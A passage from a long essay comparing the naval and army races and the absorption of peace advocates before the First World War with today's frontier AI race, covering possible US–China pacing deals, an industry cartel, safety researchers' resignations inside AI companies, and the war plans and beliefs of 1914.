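The November essay describes the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic argues elsewhere that America mainly needs to avoid squandering its advantage, and warns that Chinese companies could catch up if Washington fails to close loopholes that give them access to computing power. To Beijing, this would look like a request to accept inspections and remain behind. Tirpitz rejected Churchill's proposed naval holiday partly because it would have preserved Britain's lead.

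China would probably ask for chips. The United States could hardly agree to supply them in large numbers, since the purpose of the agreement would be to limit them. A cap on American computing power would be a concession more consistent with that purpose, but also more painful, because the companies affected are spending heavily on data centres and expect to earn the money back.

A limit on speed at the frontier, such as a waiting period, could suit China better than a cap on totals because it restricts whoever is ahead. Chinese companies that mostly follow American advances would lose little by accepting it and might narrow the gap. For the same reason, an American president who cares most about winning would be reluctant to offer it. Loss of control over AI is the one danger that both governments have equal reason to fear, so limits aimed directly at it, such as a ban on AI systems that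 build their successors without human involvement, would leave the least to bargain over.

Any agreement would also have to deal with models that are already public. Once a developer has released a model such as Kimi K3 for download, nobody can recall it. An agreement could delay stronger models, but countries and companies outside it could keep improving the released ones.

### The arms control dead zone and the cartel proposal

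*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, offers a general explanation of why AI is so difficult to limit by treaty. It classifies technologies by how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the economy. Inspections have to be intrusive when the uses look alike, but if the technology is also widely used, intrusive inspections reveal too much about other military and economic activities. A technology with both problems falls into a "dead zone" where arms control is very unlikely.

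Battleships were outside this zone, because nobody could mistake a dreadnought for a merchant ship and inspecting one revealed little about the rest of the economy. AI seems to belong inside it, because a model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in a company's software can also find those flaws for an attacker, and armies, banks and hospitals may all use the same model.

The argument is strongest against a ban on military AI. The proposals of 2026 instead aim to slow the rate at which models become more capable, whoever uses them. An inspector enforcing a cap on training would not need to know whether a model was for a bank or an army, which removes much of the first difficulty, that of telling civilian from military use. The second difficulty remains, because even a simple measure of a data centre's activity could expose commercial and military secrets.

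Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel of states and firms as an alternative to conventional arms control. A cartel is a group of suppliers who agree to restrict what they sell or produce. It could suit AI because a few companies control the chips and the best models, and know more about them than any government does. The companies could notice suspicious orders, watch one another, and refuse to supply anyone who broke the rules. Countries that export nuclear technology have done something similar since the 1970s, when India's nuclear test led them to agree on common conditions for sales.

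Oil producers can profit from restraint because scarcity raises the price, but an AI company that holds back a model may lose customers to one that does not. Members would therefore need another reward, such as guaranteed chips or government contracts. Competition law is also meant to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict output, so governments would have to grant an exemption, which would make the charge of regulatory capture much harder to answer.

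Whether to include China is a worse problem. If the cartel excluded China, the Chinese government could see this as an attempt at domination and put more money into its own chips, which would weaken the cartel's main source of power. If the cartel included China, the members would again have to inspect one another. The cartel therefore looks more useful as a way for the United States and its allies to slow their own companies than as a substitute for a deal between the United States and China.

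### Leaders who call for restraint and keep building

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra nine days before Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. On the day of the White House accord, as Basu reports, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

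In the trust game, a player who prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will still race until it is confident enough that the others will stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. An executive who believed this could sincerely ask for rules that bind everyone while continuing to build.

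A leading company could also call for a joint slowdown in order to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company is currently winning. If every company slows equally, the leader stays ahead and has more time to sell the best product. Amodei himself lists as an advantage of coordinated pacing that it would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead". Partly for this reason, Karpf concludes that the industry should not be left to police itself, whatever its leaders believe.

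A leader can have both motives, as Churchill probably did, so the sacrifices a leader will accept are better evidence of motive than what the leader says. Anthropic's support for export controls is weak evidence, because they mainly hurt its Chinese competitors. The proposed waiting period is better evidence, because it would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones and so would delay the leading company most. But Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, while recommending that the law require 60 to 90 days for everyone. It may have chosen the shorter wait because it fears losing its place, or because it wants credit without giving up much.

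Anthropic's next steps should be more revealing. Amodei has said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same 14-day wait and let evaluators confirm it, a company held back only by fear of its rivals should be ready to offer 30 days. If Anthropic found a new reason to stay at 14, or dropped the wait once Congress lost interest, the strategic explanation would become much more likely. OpenAI's leaders face an equivalent test, because they can match Anthropic's wait before any law requires it.

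## How advocates of restraint were drawn into the effort

The Socialist International, a federation of socialist parties and labour organisations, was the largest organised opponent of the arms race before 1914. Its most powerful member was the German Social Democratic Party. The International repeatedly promised to oppose war, but on 4 August 1914 the German party's deputies voted to fund Germany's war effort.

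### The pledges of Stuttgart and Basel

At Stuttgart in August 1907, 884 delegates from 25 countries debated what socialists should do if war threatened. The French, led by Jean Jaurès, wanted to commit every party to mass strikes and insurrection. According to Riddell's *1907* (2007), August Bebel and the other German leaders replied that such a pledge would endanger their party's legal status and that nobody could dictate tactics in advance.

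The delegates unanimously adopted a compromise, which Marxists Internet Archive's *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907* reproduces. The compromise required socialist members of parliament "not to grant any money" for armaments. If war was imminent, the parties had to do all they could to prevent it, by whatever means they thought most effective. If war came anyway, they had to work for a quick end to it and use the crisis to bring down capitalism.

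In November 1912, during the First Balkan War, an emergency socialist congress at Basel repeated the pledge. In its manifesto, the congress celebrated the "complete unanimity" of socialists everywhere and asked Britain and Germany to stop enlarging their fleets (Marxists Internet Archive, *Basel Congress, November 24–25, 1912*).

The pledge was sincere, but no party had promised a particular action, so none could count on what the others would do. In late July 1914 the leaders of the French and German trade unions met in Brussels and talked for five minutes without a common language. Joll (2015) reports in *The Second International 1889–1914* that the French leader seems to have offered a general strike if the Germans would strike too, and that the German leader kept silent. The German party's leaders had unanimously rejected a general strike that spring. The International also recognised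 every nation's right to defend itself, and left each party to judge whether its own country was the victim.

### The German vote for war credits

On 25 July the German party called for mass meetings against the war, and its members demonstrated for several days. But Buse notes in *Ebert and the Coming of World War I* that on 29 July the party assured the government it was planning no strike or sabotage. The next day Friedrich Ebert, one of its two chairmen, left for Zurich with a colleague so that some of the leadership would survive if the government suppressed the party.

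On 1 August another official, Hermann Müller, went to Paris to seek a common policy with the French socialists. He told them he could not imagine his party voting for war credits, the loans that would pay for the war. They said they would certainly vote for credits if Germany attacked France. Both sides liked the idea of abstaining together, but neither promised to do it.

On 3 August, after two days of argument during which one of the leaders burst into tears, the German Socialist deputies decided by 78 votes to 14 to support the war loans. Hugo Haase, one of the party's two chairmen, was among the 14, but he accepted the majority's decision and read out the party's statement in parliament the next day. That statement, *The Socialists Support the War* (Haase, 1914), blamed the disaster on the supporters of the arms race and announced that the party would vote for the loans. The deputies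 voted as a bloc, except for Fritz Kunert, who slipped out of the chamber beforehand.

Members gave several reasons:

- They believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia, whose government socialists considered the most oppressive in Europe. Joll finds that in the last days of the crisis the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was working mainly to make Russia look like the attacker, especially to the Social Democrats. The French socialists voted for their own war credits on the same day, to resist Germany.
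- They feared for the organisation. In 1910 the party had discovered that the authorities might destroy it and arrest its leaders in spite of their parliamentary immunity. Buse considers the party's survival an overriding concern in these days.
- They thought their voters expected it. One deputy recalled that reservists at the station had asked him not to be stingy in voting money, and that a colleague had predicted that popular anger would sweep the party away if it refused.
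- The minority put party unity above its own view of the war.
- Some hoped for the political recognition that the German state had always denied them, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

Historians dispute the claim about voters. The World Socialist Web Site (2014) quotes the historian Oliver Janz, who says the grassroots in no way forced socialist leaders to support the war. The website belongs to a political movement that wants to blame those leaders, but the large peace meetings of the previous week support Janz's view. However, opinion may have changed when Russia mobilised.

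The government did not need these votes to get its money, because the Social Democrats held only 110 of the 397 seats. It did need workers to answer the call-up and keep the factories running, and the party helped by accepting a political truce during the war. This is the strongest evidence that advocates of restraint were drawn into the effort before 1914, but it is weaker evidence that a refusal would have prevented anything. Serbia's two socialist deputies voted against their country's credits, and the Russian socialists abstained and disclaimed all responsibility, yet both countries fought.

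Some of the German deputies later withdrew their support. Karl Liebknecht voted against new war credits in December 1914, and twenty deputies did so a year later, according to 1914-1918-online's *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)*. The party split in 1917, and the war continued for another year and a half.

### British ministers who stayed

Many members of Britain's Liberal cabinet also opposed entering the war. Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary, organised them and kept a journal, which Young published in *Lewis Harcourt's Journal of the 1914 War Crisis*. On 26 July Harcourt told the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, that he would not take part in a European war under any circumstances. The next day he counted eleven ministers in a "Peace Party" that would break up the cabinet if necessary. On 30 July he hoped he could "still smash our Cabinet before they can commit the crime".

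On 2 August the cabinet let Edward Grey promise France that the British navy would stop any German naval attack on the French coast. John Burns, the trade minister, regarded this as a declaration of war and resigned. Lord Beauchamp complained that the cabinet had "jockeyed" the peace group, but Harcourt accepted the promise because he thought Britain had its own interest in keeping the German fleet out of the Channel. That afternoon the group agreed that it would not support going to war merely because German troops crossed Belgium, though it would regard a lasting threat to Belgian independence as a threat to a vital British interest.

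By 3 August Belgium had rejected a German ultimatum, and Harcourt was telling the cabinet that it would be a great advantage if Germany declared war first. Late on 4 August he offered to seize or destroy a German wireless station in Africa.

Four ministers had offered to resign, but only Burns and the elderly John Morley left. Beauchamp and John Simon withdrew their letters. Hansard's *HC Deb 05 August 1914 vol 65 c1961* (1914) records Asquith's announcement that Beauchamp would take Morley's post and Walter Runciman would take Burns's. Both replacements came from the peace group. A junior minister, Charles Trevelyan, also resigned.

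Those who stayed in the cabinet had a serious argument that resigning would not keep Britain out of the war. On 2 August Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, offered the government his party's support for a war. If the cabinet collapsed, the Conservatives could form a coalition with the Liberals who wanted to fight and take Britain to war. Young concludes in *Conservative Leaders, Coalition and Britain's Decision for War in 1914* that such a coalition was a very real possibility. A week earlier, Harcourt had thought the opposite, that if his group brought down the government to prevent a war, no other government could start one.

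Circumstances had also changed. In late July the quarrel was about Serbia, but a week later Germany was invading Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed since 1839. A minister could honestly change his mind. Jackson (2015), in *John Morley's resignation in August 1914*, is more sceptical and thinks Belgium gave former opponents of the war an emotional pretext. These ministers had also not been appointed to prevent war, so they are a looser example of absorption than a party that had pledged to oppose it.

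Resigning achieved little. Morley retired to his library and never campaigned against the war, and *The Times* reported that when Asquith announced the resignations nobody showed "the slightest concern". Jackson blames Morley for failing to lead when he still could have. Morley had even told the waverers that his resignation would be different from theirs, because he was near the end of his life and they had work ahead of them.

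### The steps of absorption

The two cases have five steps in common.

1. The role depends on the institution. The German party needed its legal status, its newspapers and its funds, and a British minister could influence the cabinet only while he belonged to it.
2. The people in the role judge the rival to be worse. For the Social Democrats this was the Russian government, and for the Liberal ministers it was a cabinet that included the Conservatives.
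3. They conclude that they must stay to have any influence.
4. Each concession is small. In 1913 the Social Democrats voted against enlarging the army but for a tax on wealth that would pay for it, because they had long wanted such taxes. On 3 August 1914 Harcourt had Asquith's written assurance that no army would go to France, and the cabinet approved sending one three days later.
5. The role lends legitimacy to the effort. Two Liberal politicians told Harcourt on 30 July that they would assume peace was safe for as long as he remained in the cabinet. Lloyd George complained to Morley that his resignation would put those who stayed in "a great hole", according to The Spectator (1928).

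This can happen without anyone being dishonest, and each decision may be correct. A reader who thinks Britain was right to fight will also think Harcourt was right to stay. The danger is that people can give the same reasons for staying after every concession, because there is usually a worse rival and always some influence left to lose. Someone who wants to guard against this can write down in advance what would make them leave, and show it to a person who will hold them to it.

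The steps fit AI companies fairly well. A safety researcher depends on the company for access to its strongest models, computing power, and pay that often includes shares. The rival that seems worse is a less careful company or China. Concessions can be as small as a shorter test or a revised threshold, like the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Legislators and customers may also take a safety team as proof that someone has the danger under control.

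But a researcher can leave an AI company far more easily than a German socialist could defy a government at war. Nobody will arrest a researcher who resigns, and other companies, universities and nonprofits will compete to hire them. Money and the hope of influence therefore explain more of why researchers take part than they did for the socialists, and fear explains less.

### The case that safety work feeds the race

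Some of the harshest critics of safety-minded AI companies come from the AI safety community. They argue that founding companies for the sake of safety has repeatedly added a competitor. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google DeepMind, and ABC15 notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, citing concerns about how it was governed. Each company attracted idealistic engineers and investors, then needed billions of dollars and a commercial product to stay at the frontier. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team usually makes a race more dangerous.

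The critics also point to what safety researchers built. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei, while still at OpenAI, wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with it. He argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible to gain a lead, but delay releasing them. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. In 2020 his team produced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI began selling access to it within weeks, which Amodei had not intended. The lead he had wanted for safety work gave OpenAI a commercial advantage, and researchers at several other companies asked for money to build similar models.

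Safety methods also made the models easier to sell. In 2017 researchers including Amodei and Jan Leike published a way of training AI on human judgements, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, the system learns to predict which one they will prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward in further training. The researchers wanted AI to follow goals that are hard to write down. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method.

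Finally, the critics say that safety staff reassure people who would otherwise demand limits. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has recommended jobs at Anthropic to people who want to reduce the dangers of AI, and critics say this helps a leading competitor recruit. They argue that concern for safety no longer restrains anyone if every company uses it to justify moving fast.

The evidence about GPT-3 is the strongest part of this case, because few organisations were ready to spend so much on language models in 2019. Hao concludes that no other company would have done so until ChatGPT showed that language models could earn money. That is hard to prove, because Google had invented the underlying design and had the chips, and might have done the same only a little later. The argument about reassurance is weaker, since nobody has measured whether legislators would have acted sooner if the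 companies had employed no safety researchers.

### The reply from inside the companies

Defenders of joining AI developers point out that several American and Chinese companies can now build powerful models, and that all of them would continue even if the most careful researchers resigned. A safety researcher who joins in 2026 therefore adds little to the speed of the race, but may be one of the few people able to find a dangerous flaw before a model is released.

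Much of this work requires access to the strongest models, which only the companies have. Outsiders can study older models or those that anyone can download, but may miss behaviour that appears only in more capable ones. Insiders can also establish practices that others copy and legislators later write into law, as happened with published safety frameworks. On this view, it is an advantage that safety methods help to sell products, because even a careless company will adopt a method its customers want.

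Insiders can also give warnings that outsiders could not. Evan Hubinger's and Jakub Pachocki's warnings carried weight because both men help to run the research they were warning about, and more than a thousand AI company employees signed the summer's open letter about pacing. But such warnings help only if people act on them. Leo Szilard, whose warning to Roosevelt had helped to start the Manhattan Project, organised a petition in July 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The American government did not follow his advice.

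The German rocket society offers some support for the claim that others will continue the work. According to dynomight's *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, this club of space enthusiasts refused an army contract in 1932, but the army then hired its most talented members one by one, starting with Wernher von Braun. By 1944, German V-2 rockets were falling on London. The club's refusal did not stop the weapon, because each member could still decide separately. However, the army wanted these members because their skills mattered.

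The argument that someone else would do the job can also count against those who use it, because a replacement who would do a researcher's capability work equally well might do the safety work equally well too. Staying is easiest to defend for people with unusual judgement or authority, and hardest for those whose work mainly improves the product. A group may also be impossible to replace even if each of its members could be replaced. Harcourt could do nothing alone, but nine resignations would have brought down the government.

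### Resignations and disbanded teams

In 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to research how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's reason. Leike also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This complaint is more specific, and outsiders could in principle check it.

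The table lists other prominent departures and reorganisations.

| When | Company | Person or team | Stated reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Miles Brundage and the AGI Readiness team | Brundage wanted more freedom to publish |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | Rosie Campbell, safety researcher | Changes at the company over the previous year |
| January 2025 (announced) | OpenAI | Steven Adler, safety researcher | The race to AGI is a "very risky gamble" |
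| February 2026 | OpenAI | Mission Alignment team | Disbanded after 16 months; its leader became "chief futurist" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research | The difficulty of letting values govern actions |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Caitlin Kalinowski, robotics | The company's deal with the Pentagon |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety | Left as OpenAI merged safety into research |
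| September 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon | The race is "out of control" |

These people left for different reasons. Adler blamed competition most directly, arguing that a lab that wants to be responsible still faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up (Nolan, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, 2025). Kalinowski objected to how OpenAI had gone ahead with its military partnership (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

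A list of resignations also leaves out everyone who stayed. Tech Brew (2026) accepts that turnover at large technology companies is normal but sees a wider ethical problem in so many prominent exits within a short time. Showing that safety staff leave unusually often would require comparing their departure rate with that of other researchers at the same companies.

OpenAI ended three teams with a long-term safety mission in less than two years. But closing a team eliminates its role instead of changing its function, so the merger of safety into research is a more likely case of absorption. According to The Next Web, the merger was supposed to give safety a more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches. It could do so, because researchers who join a project early can change its design. It could equally leave them reporting to managers whose main task is to finish the next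 model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what they could publish. This suggests that OpenAI was absorbing its advocates of restraint, but it is one critic's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

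People who resign from an AI company can strengthen a competitor or create one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, another company trying to build the technology he worries about. John Schulman, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, also moved to Anthropic in 2024 and joined the new company Thinking Machines the next year.

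### Decisions that insiders changed

Insiders have sometimes slowed or stopped a project. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages over about nine months because staff worried about misuse. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic followed with a public product only in March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in what became an enormous market. Its delay is good evidence that insiders had influence, although it happened before the company had large revenues to protect.

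Ordinary employees have had some success too. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

The boldest attempt at restraint came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days, and Fortune reports that three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The staff showed that a joint threat to resign can reverse a decision almost at once, but they used it to bring back the leader the board had dismissed.

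Anthropic's delay of training in November 2026 may be another success for insiders, since it followed months of public warnings from its own staff. But Amodei had himself reached similar conclusions by September, so it is unclear how much employees influenced the decision.

### Evidence that would distinguish absorption from influence

Job titles and statements of concern look the same in both cases. The following records would be more informative.

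| Record | Suggests absorption | Suggests influence |
|---|---|---|
| Objections before a launch | Staff object, and the product ships unchanged and on time | Some objections delay, alter or cancel a launch that the company badly wanted |
| Computing power | The company promises a share for safety and does not deliver it | Safety teams receive their share even when products are short of chips |
| Choice of research | Nearly all the work also makes products more attractive | Some of it is expensive and invisible to customers |
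| Publication | Managers block findings that would embarrass the company | The company publishes them, or lets outsiders do so |
| Lobbying | Executives cite their safety teams as a reason to avoid regulation | The company supports rules that would cost it more than its rivals |
| Limits set in advance | The company relaxes a limit as it gets close | It keeps the limit, or shows that the danger is smaller than it thought |

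A single company's record can be mixed. Anthropic asked California to weaken a safety bill in 2024 and endorsed a milder one in 2025. It relaxed its promise to pause but let in outside evaluators. Leike's complaint about computing power and Kokotajlo's about publication count against OpenAI in 2024, but its pauses in 2026 count in its favour.

Even a long list of launches that safety teams changed would not show whether safety roles speed up the race as a whole. A safety team might delay three products by a month each and also invent a training method that brings the next generation of models forward by a year. A fair account would have to include both effects, and the second is much harder to measure because every competitor may benefit from the method.

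The record of objections would be the easiest to collect. Before each launch, the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could ask safety staff privately what they wanted changed, then compare the answers with what the company released. They could publish the totals without revealing technical secrets.

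## Beliefs and war plans that became hard to change

The deputies and ministers who gave way in August 1914 had only days to change anyone's mind. By then many European generals and politicians had believed for years that attackers had the advantage and that a great war was coming anyway. German leaders also thought their chances of winning it were getting worse. The armies had written detailed war plans around these beliefs, and historians still argue whether the beliefs and plans together trapped the men who had to decide.

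### The cult of the offensive

The weapons of the period favoured the defender. A few soldiers in a trench with machine guns and barbed wire could stop a much larger force, and railways could bring up reserves faster than attackers could advance on foot. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that Europeans nevertheless came to believe that the attacker had the advantage, and that this was a principal cause of the war. Every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Even some Belgian officers wanted to attack, so that the great powers would not ignore Belgium.

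The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker, but he left out the defenders' trenches. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and everyone fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fired ten times a minute, the difference would grow to 10,000. But if a trench stops nine in ten of the attackers' bullets, only 200 of their 2,000 get through, against the defenders' 1,000. Firing ten times as fast then raises the defenders' advantage from 800 bullets a minute to 8,000.

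Armies had their own reasons to favor the offensive. The political scientist Jack Snyder pointed out that an offensive plan lets a general staff choose the time and place of battle, and justifies a larger, more prestigious army. Contrary evidence did little to change officers' minds. Many had watched or read about the trenches and machine guns of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, but the Japanese had won by attacking, so these officers concluded that brave infantry could attack successfully if the commander accepted the losses.

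If attacking is easy, a few more troops or a few days' head start can decide a war. This gives governments two reasons to start one. They may go to war *pre-emptively*, because they expect the side that moves first to gain, or *preventively*, because the balance of power is shifting against them and they would rather fight now than later. Van Evera finds both motives in July 1914.

He also finds a widespread belief that the war would be short. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, expected a "brief storm". But the German army was gloomier. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses evidence that Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff from 1906, had predicted a "long and tedious struggle" against France alone. Some of his staff thought it was impossible to surround and destroy the French army. When his Austrian counterpart asked in May 1914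 what he would do if the western attack failed, Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could. French generals were more confident of a quick victory. People therefore often give too much weight to the short-war illusion when explaining Germany's actions, and too little to its fear of a worsening balance.

### The army race and the deadline of 1917

The German army law of 1912 added about 29,000 men. That autumn Serbia and its allies defeated the Ottoman Empire in the First Balkan War, which left Austria-Hungary with a stronger enemy to its south and Germany with a weaker friend. The German law of 1913 added about four times as many men. France replied with its three-year service law and Russia with its "Great Programme", which provided for 40% more soldiers and 29% more officers. French loans were also paying for railways that would bring the Russian army to the German border several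 days sooner.

Bethmann Hollweg and the Kaiser had justified the German increases as protection, but according to Van Evera the increases provoked an even larger build-up by France and Russia, which alarmed Germany. In May 1914 Moltke urged Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, to provoke a war soon, while Germany could still win. Shortly before the July crisis Jagow wrote that in a few years Russia would "crush us by the number of her soldiers". Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

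Germany could have done more to keep up. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose work Jervis and colleagues discuss, calculates that it was spending only about 3.5% of its national income on its armed forces and could have afforded more, but that its political institutions made the money hard to raise. There was also resistance within the army. In 1913 the war ministry turned down part of the general staff's request because it did not want to recruit so many officers from outside the nobility. German leaders treated the 1917 deadline as if it depended only on Russia, although it also depended on how much Germany raised in taxes and whom its army accepted as officers.

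The most notorious example of this thinking is the "war council" of 8 December 1912, which the Kaiser called after learning that Britain would probably support France in a European war. He summoned his senior officers but not the chancellor. Moltke told the meeting that he considered war unavoidable, "and: the sooner the better". Tirpitz wanted to wait 18 months, until the navy had finished widening the Kiel Canal.

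Almost all historians have dropped the German historian Fritz Fischer's claim that the meeting decided on war and merely postponed it, and Fischer himself denied in 1988 that he had ever made it. The widened canal did open in June 1914, 18 months after the meeting and four days before the assassination in Sarajevo, but engineers had been working on it since 1907. An admiral who attended the meeting wrote in his diary that the result was practically nil, and Germany made only modest economic preparations in the months that followed.

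Generals elsewhere also called war inevitable. In November 1912 Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, told the prime minister that war was unavoidable and that Russia would benefit from an early start, though in private he was much less sure of his army. The British ambassador in Paris reported in early 1913 that many French people expected war within two years and thought that sooner might be better. Yet the powers had settled every recent crisis without fighting each other. In Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among three historians, the moderator notes that some scholars now call the war "improbable". People who thought war was certain saw each settlement as a postponement, so the settlements did not weaken their belief.

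### The Schlieffen plan and the mobilisation timetables

General Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, designed the German plan for a war on two fronts. Nearly the whole army would march through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then go east by rail to fight the Russians. This made sense given what German planners believed. They expected France to attack anyway if Germany fought Russia. France was closer and would be ready sooner, and they thought Britain could not send enough troops in time to matter. Under an older plan from the 1880s, by Moltke's uncle, Germany would have defended in the west and made a limited attack in the east. Van Evera thinks this plan would have served Germany far better. In 1913 the general staff stopped updating its eastern plan.

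The western plan also depended on capturing the railway junction of Liège before the Belgians could prepare its defences or blow up its bridges and tunnels. German troops therefore had to cross the border almost as soon as mobilisation began. Other armies could mobilise and wait, but Germany had no plan for doing so. The general staff kept the attack on Liège so secret that Bethmann Hollweg did not know about it.

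| Date in 1914 | Military step | Effect on the choices that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 July | Russia secretly begins preparing to mobilise | German intelligence notices within two days, and Moltke grows anxious |
| 28–29 July | Russia announces a mobilisation against Austria-Hungary only, but its generals say they have no plan for one | The Tsar's ministers think they must mobilise fully or back down |
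| 29 July | The Tsar approves general mobilisation, then cancels it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser | Diplomats gain less than a day |
| 30 July | The Tsar changes his mind again, and general mobilisation begins | Each day now reduces the time Germany has to defeat France |
| 31 July | Germany sends Russia an ultimatum to stop within 12 hours | Hardly any time is left to negotiate |
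| 1 August | Germany mobilises and its troops enter Luxembourg | The Kaiser asks to fight only in the east, and Moltke says it is impossible |
| 2–4 August | Germany demands passage through Belgium, then invades | Britain enters the war |

Officials believed that a delay of days or even hours could do serious harm. Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, warned the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every 24 hours of delay. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, hoped to mobilise in secret, and was astonished when the German ambassador arrived with one of the red posters calling up reservists. By Van Evera's count, governments noticed most of each other's hidden preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. Mobilising first could therefore gain a country two to four days at most. That lead would matter much only if a slightly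 stronger army could quickly overrun its neighbour, and the next four years of war showed that it could not.

The plans were probably less rigid than the generals claimed. After the war, the former head of the German army's railway section published a study arguing that he could have turned most of the troops east. Russian officers may have exaggerated the difficulty of a partial mobilisation because they thought it dangerous to leave the German border unguarded. The lack of a partial plan may not have mattered much. Van Evera notes that Germany seems to have decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilisation, before it knew about the full one.

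### Trapped leaders or deliberate gamblers

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable", and others have described statesmen who tried to avoid war but found that military schedules forced them to continue towards it. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among several governments and gives more attention to Serbia and Russia than earlier accounts did. Despite the book's title, the people Clark describes calculate constantly, but they fail to foresee the combined effect of their calculations.

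Fischer thought that Germany's leaders decided in early July to use the assassination to start a war against France and Russia, and then delayed only so that Russia would look like the aggressor. Keir Lieber, an American political scientist, argued in 2007 that German documents discovered since Fischer wrote support a similar view. In his view, Germany's leaders expected a long and terrible war and chose it anyway to make Germany dominant in Europe. If he is right, neither a cult of the offensive nor a spiral of fear explains much about the most important decision of the crisis.

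In the main essay of the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg rejects both Fischer's view that Germany plotted the war and Taylor's view that mobilisation timetables caused it. He finds no proof that Germany had decided on a European war in early July, when its leaders still hoped to confine the fighting to Serbia. He also doubts that the generals took control from the politicians. Everyone knew that mobilising could bring on a war. Each government raised the danger to make the others give way, and few people discussed the terms of a possible settlement. Trachtenberg also finds preventive thinking in Paris. On 6 August, with the war already under way, President Raymond Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate, because a peace without victory would leave it as strong as before.

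Two replies in the forum dispute this parallel. Dale Copeland argues that France and Russia would have preferred to keep the peace and prepared to fight only when they saw that war was about to start, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a local success against Serbia. Stephen Schuker adds that in France and Russia preventive-war thinking was largely confined to soldiers, who had little political power, and that Germany had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would attack. Robert Jervis, who introduces the forum, thinks Germany's fears were not unreasonable and predicts that historians will never agree for long.

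Leaders' ignorance of their own armies' plans is the best evidence that they were trapped. Bethmann Hollweg conducted German diplomacy without knowing about the plan to seize Liège, and Sazonov announced a partial mobilisation that the Russian army had not planned. The best evidence against this view is that the Tsar cancelled his order for general mobilisation on 29 July and the army obeyed. He reinstated it the next day because his ministers persuaded him that waiting was more dangerous than war. Beliefs about the advantage of attacking and the danger of delay therefore explain most of what popular accounts attribute to railway timetables. The plans also mattered, mainly because men who held those beliefs had stopped preparing alternatives.

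### The belief that the first to superintelligence wins

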